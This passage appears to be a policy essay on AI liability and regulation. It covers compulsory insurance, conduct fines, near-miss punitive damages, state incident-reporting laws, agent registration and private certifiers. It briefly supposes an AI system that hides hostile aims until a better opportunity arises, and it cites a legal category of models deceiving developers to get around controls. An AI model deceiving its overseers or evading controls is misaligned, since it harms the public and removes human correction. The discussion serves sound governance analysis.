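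Birch Freight has an easy case because it is a business with a contract. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes a harder one, in which people use AI for legal help because they can't afford a lawyer. If the advice is bad, they need a lawyer to sue. The provider's terms may also limit its liability, and many providers are young companies with little money to pay damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Few people will sue over a $300 loss, even if a $3 precaution would have prevented it. An agency can combine thousands of such complaints into one case.

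Compulsory insurance is one way to deal with firms that can't pay. Suppose a firm worth $5 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. It would lose only $50,000 a year on average, but an insurer that covered the whole loss would charge about $500,000. A $100,000 safeguard that halves the risk would save the uninsured firm $25,000 and the insured one $250,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law must require insurance because a firm gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay. The insurer must also be able to check that the safeguard is running, so insurance depends on auditability as much as fines do.

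### Harm that nobody can undo

No penalty brings back the victims of an engineered pandemic. A developer that would go bankrupt after a thousand deaths also has nothing more to lose if ten million people die. Leicht adds in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that a developer that believes it is about to release a world-changing system may not worry about liability, because it expects any judgment to come after the system has changed the world.

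These are good reasons to act before harm occurs, but a conduct rule can do that by punishing a failure to take precautions. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, the authorities fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, whether or not it leaks. Because the fine has to match only the expected harm, it can be lower than a fine for a spill, and the company is more likely to be able to pay it.

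Suppose that poor security for a model's weights creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million, so if inspectors find half of such failures, the penalty should be $20 million. A large developer could pay that, but not $100 billion. Unlike pre-release approval, this penalty lets the developer release the model without permission. But nobody knows the real probability of disaster. An authority that can suspend operations until the developer fixes the fault doesn't need as precise an estimate, though it does need to know which precautions work. That is much clearer for locks and passwords than for a model that might deceive its developer.

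Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, in which a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that reveals its hostile aims early and gets shut down, whereas a more cunning one would have waited for a better opportunity. Ordinary damages would cover only the small harm, so punitive damages would be added for the risk that the developer took. If one such incident in 1,000 would become a $100 billion catastrophe, each near miss represents $100 million of expected harm. A developer whose system did $1 million of damage would then owe $101 million.

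This depends on near misses happening. Weil concedes in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability works poorly for disasters that are too large to compensate and unlikely to give any warning. A developer might also learn to prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In either case, an authority would have to rely on inspecting precautions.

### Reporting incidents

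An authority can learn only from incidents it knows about. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's general deadline will be 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

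When a reporting deadline starts running may matter more than how long it is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the New York governor's memo, which counts the 72 hours from when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. Under that wording, a developer that spent six weeks deciding whether an event qualified could still report on time. Neither state's deadline helps with an incident that nobody has noticed, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which went unnoticed for 72 days.

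A New York report must give the incident's date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also lets the public file reports, which helps when victims notice a problem before the developer does. The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may accept compliance with a suitable federal standard instead, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

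California's definition covers few near misses. Of the four kinds of incident it lists, three require that harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that found its model's weights were poorly secured, but saw no sign of theft, would have no incident to report.

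The fines are also small for such large companies. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The fuller duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If such a company thought a hidden incident had an even chance of coming out, its expected fine for a first violation would be at most $500,000. The bad publicity from reporting the incident could cost far more. The risk of a lawsuit or of losing customers' trust probably gives these companies a stronger reason to report than the fine does.

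Firms have more reason to report a breach if reporting reduces the penalty for it. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a firm that confesses should pay slightly less than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. For the firm worth $5 million, that is just under $500,000 when the chance of detection is 10%, but almost $2 million when it is 50%. Good audits raise the chance of detection, so they let the law encourage confessions without giving up much of the penalty. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, point to a different reassurance in New York, where a company reporting an incident can distinguish what it controlled from what third parties controlled.

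### Developer, deployer and user

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, divides responsibility in the same way, arguing that each party should answer for the decisions it could have made differently. The developer controls training, testing and release. The platform that distributes a model controls how it checks the files and what it tells people about them. Whoever builds a product controls its permissions, and users answer for deliberate misuse. Many US states already treat drunk driving this way. The driver commits an offence, and a bar that served the driver when they were visibly drunk may also be liable.

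The $40,000 payment to a stranger could have several causes, and they lead to different parties.

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The firm gave the agent its bank login and no payment limit | The firm, as deployer |
| The developer knew that forged emails easily fooled the model but advertised it as safe for payments | The developer, perhaps together with the firm |
| An employee told the agent to pay a friend | The employee, and the firm if its controls were poor |
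| A download platform passed on a file that it knew somebody had tampered with | The platform and whoever altered the file |

Control alone doesn't guarantee that the victim gets paid. Polinsky and Shavell observe that businesses can shift a penalty between themselves by contract, so it often makes little difference which of them the law names. But the choice matters a great deal if one of them has no money. For example, a developer could sell its model through a shell company and leave the shell to face the claims. Courts can respond by also holding liable a party with some control over the insolvent one, as the law often holds employers liable for their employees.

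That remedy can go too far. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that claimants sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm used Manus and caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it contributed. Ball also notes that people can't sue a telephone company when a fraudster uses its lines, and argues that AI is a similarly basic technology. But telephone companies don't sell a product that can plan and carry out the fraud.

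In the same paper, Ball gives a reason to keep some duties on developers. If agents could commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to chase each one while the developer did nothing, even though one change to the model might prevent most of them. A developer can have a duty to take such precautions without having to pay for everything its customers do.

### Registering agents

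All this assumes that the victim can find someone to sue. Suppose a buyer's agent orders $50,000 of paper from Harlow Paper and the buyer never pays. If the agent used only an email address, Harlow may not know whose agent it was. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that governments keep a public register linking each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Companies already have to register an address where others can deliver legal papers.

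Registration raises the chance that a breach leads to a penalty. If the law also requires businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, the authorities can cancel the registration of an agent that breaks the rules, and banks and suppliers will have to turn it away. A criminal wouldn't register their agent, but an unregistered agent would find it hard to open an account or buy anything from a law-abiding business. It could still do harm that doesn't involve a business, such as sending false tips to the police.

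Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own name, as companies can. An agent with $1,000 could then make contracts worth millions, which would be an extreme case of the problem of firms that can't pay what they owe. Hadfield accepts that such agents would need assets or insurance. Until the law requires enough of either, it is safer to keep a person or company responsible.

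Hadfield also wants a confidential government register of frontier models. Developers would disclose each model's size, training data, tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration could quickly stop its sale. The power to suspend would need the same published grounds and right of appeal as a refusal to approve a model.

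### Private certifiers

Ball would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accepted extra oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and be audited every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer under tort law over harm caused by a customer's misuse. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, the developer's own use of its models, or claims under laws on matters such as civil rights.

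Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could cancel a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But if one certifier covered most of the industry, officials might hesitate to cancel its licence, because doing so would expose all those companies at once.

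Victims of misuse would bear much of the cost. If a fraudster used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue only the fraudster, who may have no money or be impossible to find. Ball suggests a milder version that limits full protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. A compensation fund paid for by certified developers would better protect victims of smaller harms.

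Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a compulsory version. The government would set the required outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Competing private regulators would work out how to test for this, and every covered company would have to hire one. The government would then check whether the regulators' methods achieved the outcome. That check suits self-driving cars, whose accidents officials can count, much better than biological weapons, because a long period without an attack is weak evidence that a regulator's tests are any good.

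Leicht broadly supports Ball's plan but fears that if private bodies did the everyday work, governments would stop building their own expertise and might be unable to intervene when a truly dangerous system appeared. Leicht also objects that developers would join only to escape a liability system that Ball considers unworkable, and that the plan therefore gives legislators a reason not to reform that system. Hadfield's version avoids this objection because it would require companies to take part.

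### Watching everyone or a few laboratories

Hammond's and Mowshowitz's objection to rules on use is strongest on enforcement. In the passage Hyperdimensional quotes, Mowshowitz predicts that checking everyone's use of AI would end in "universal surveillance", while a rule on the technology would leave a laboratory's customers free. Hammond thought conduct rules were better than use rules but still broader in scope than a compute threshold that picks out frontier laboratories.

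Rules on laboratories can cost less in total than rules on conduct. If a million firms each spent $500 a year on records for a conduct rule, the total would be $500 million. If ten laboratories each spent $10 million on compliance, the total would be $100 million. Ball disputed the objection in 2024 but agreed by 2025 that a government can oversee a handful of frontier companies without greatly expanding its own capacity.

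But a rule on laboratories leaves their customers less free than Mowshowitz suggests. A developer with a duty to prevent misuse has to look for it, and Ball includes monitoring customers' requests among the safeguards that frontier developers might provide. A few companies would then be reading what millions of people ask. Developers can't monitor the use of open-weight models at all, since the users may be untraceable. Ball considers building the monitoring into chips but rejects the idea because it could let the government spy on all AI computing.

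Enforcing conduct rules doesn't require constant monitoring when victims can detect the harm. Fraud law applies to everyone, but the police don't need to read everyone's letters because people who lose money complain. A firm can keep its own payment logs, which an authority needs to open only after a complaint or during a random check.

Random checks alone would miss too many breaches. If an authority inspected one firm in 50 and had no other way to find a breach, the chance of detection would be 2%, and a $2 million harm would require a $100 million penalty. Authorities therefore have to find most breaches through complaints from victims and reports from banks. A supplier notices when it isn't paid, but a job applicant rarely learns that a biased tool rejected her. To detect harms that victims rarely notice, an authority has to inspect the results of many decisions, and the objection about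 surveillance is strongest in these cases. The authority can reduce the intrusion by asking employers for selection rates instead of every applicant's file.
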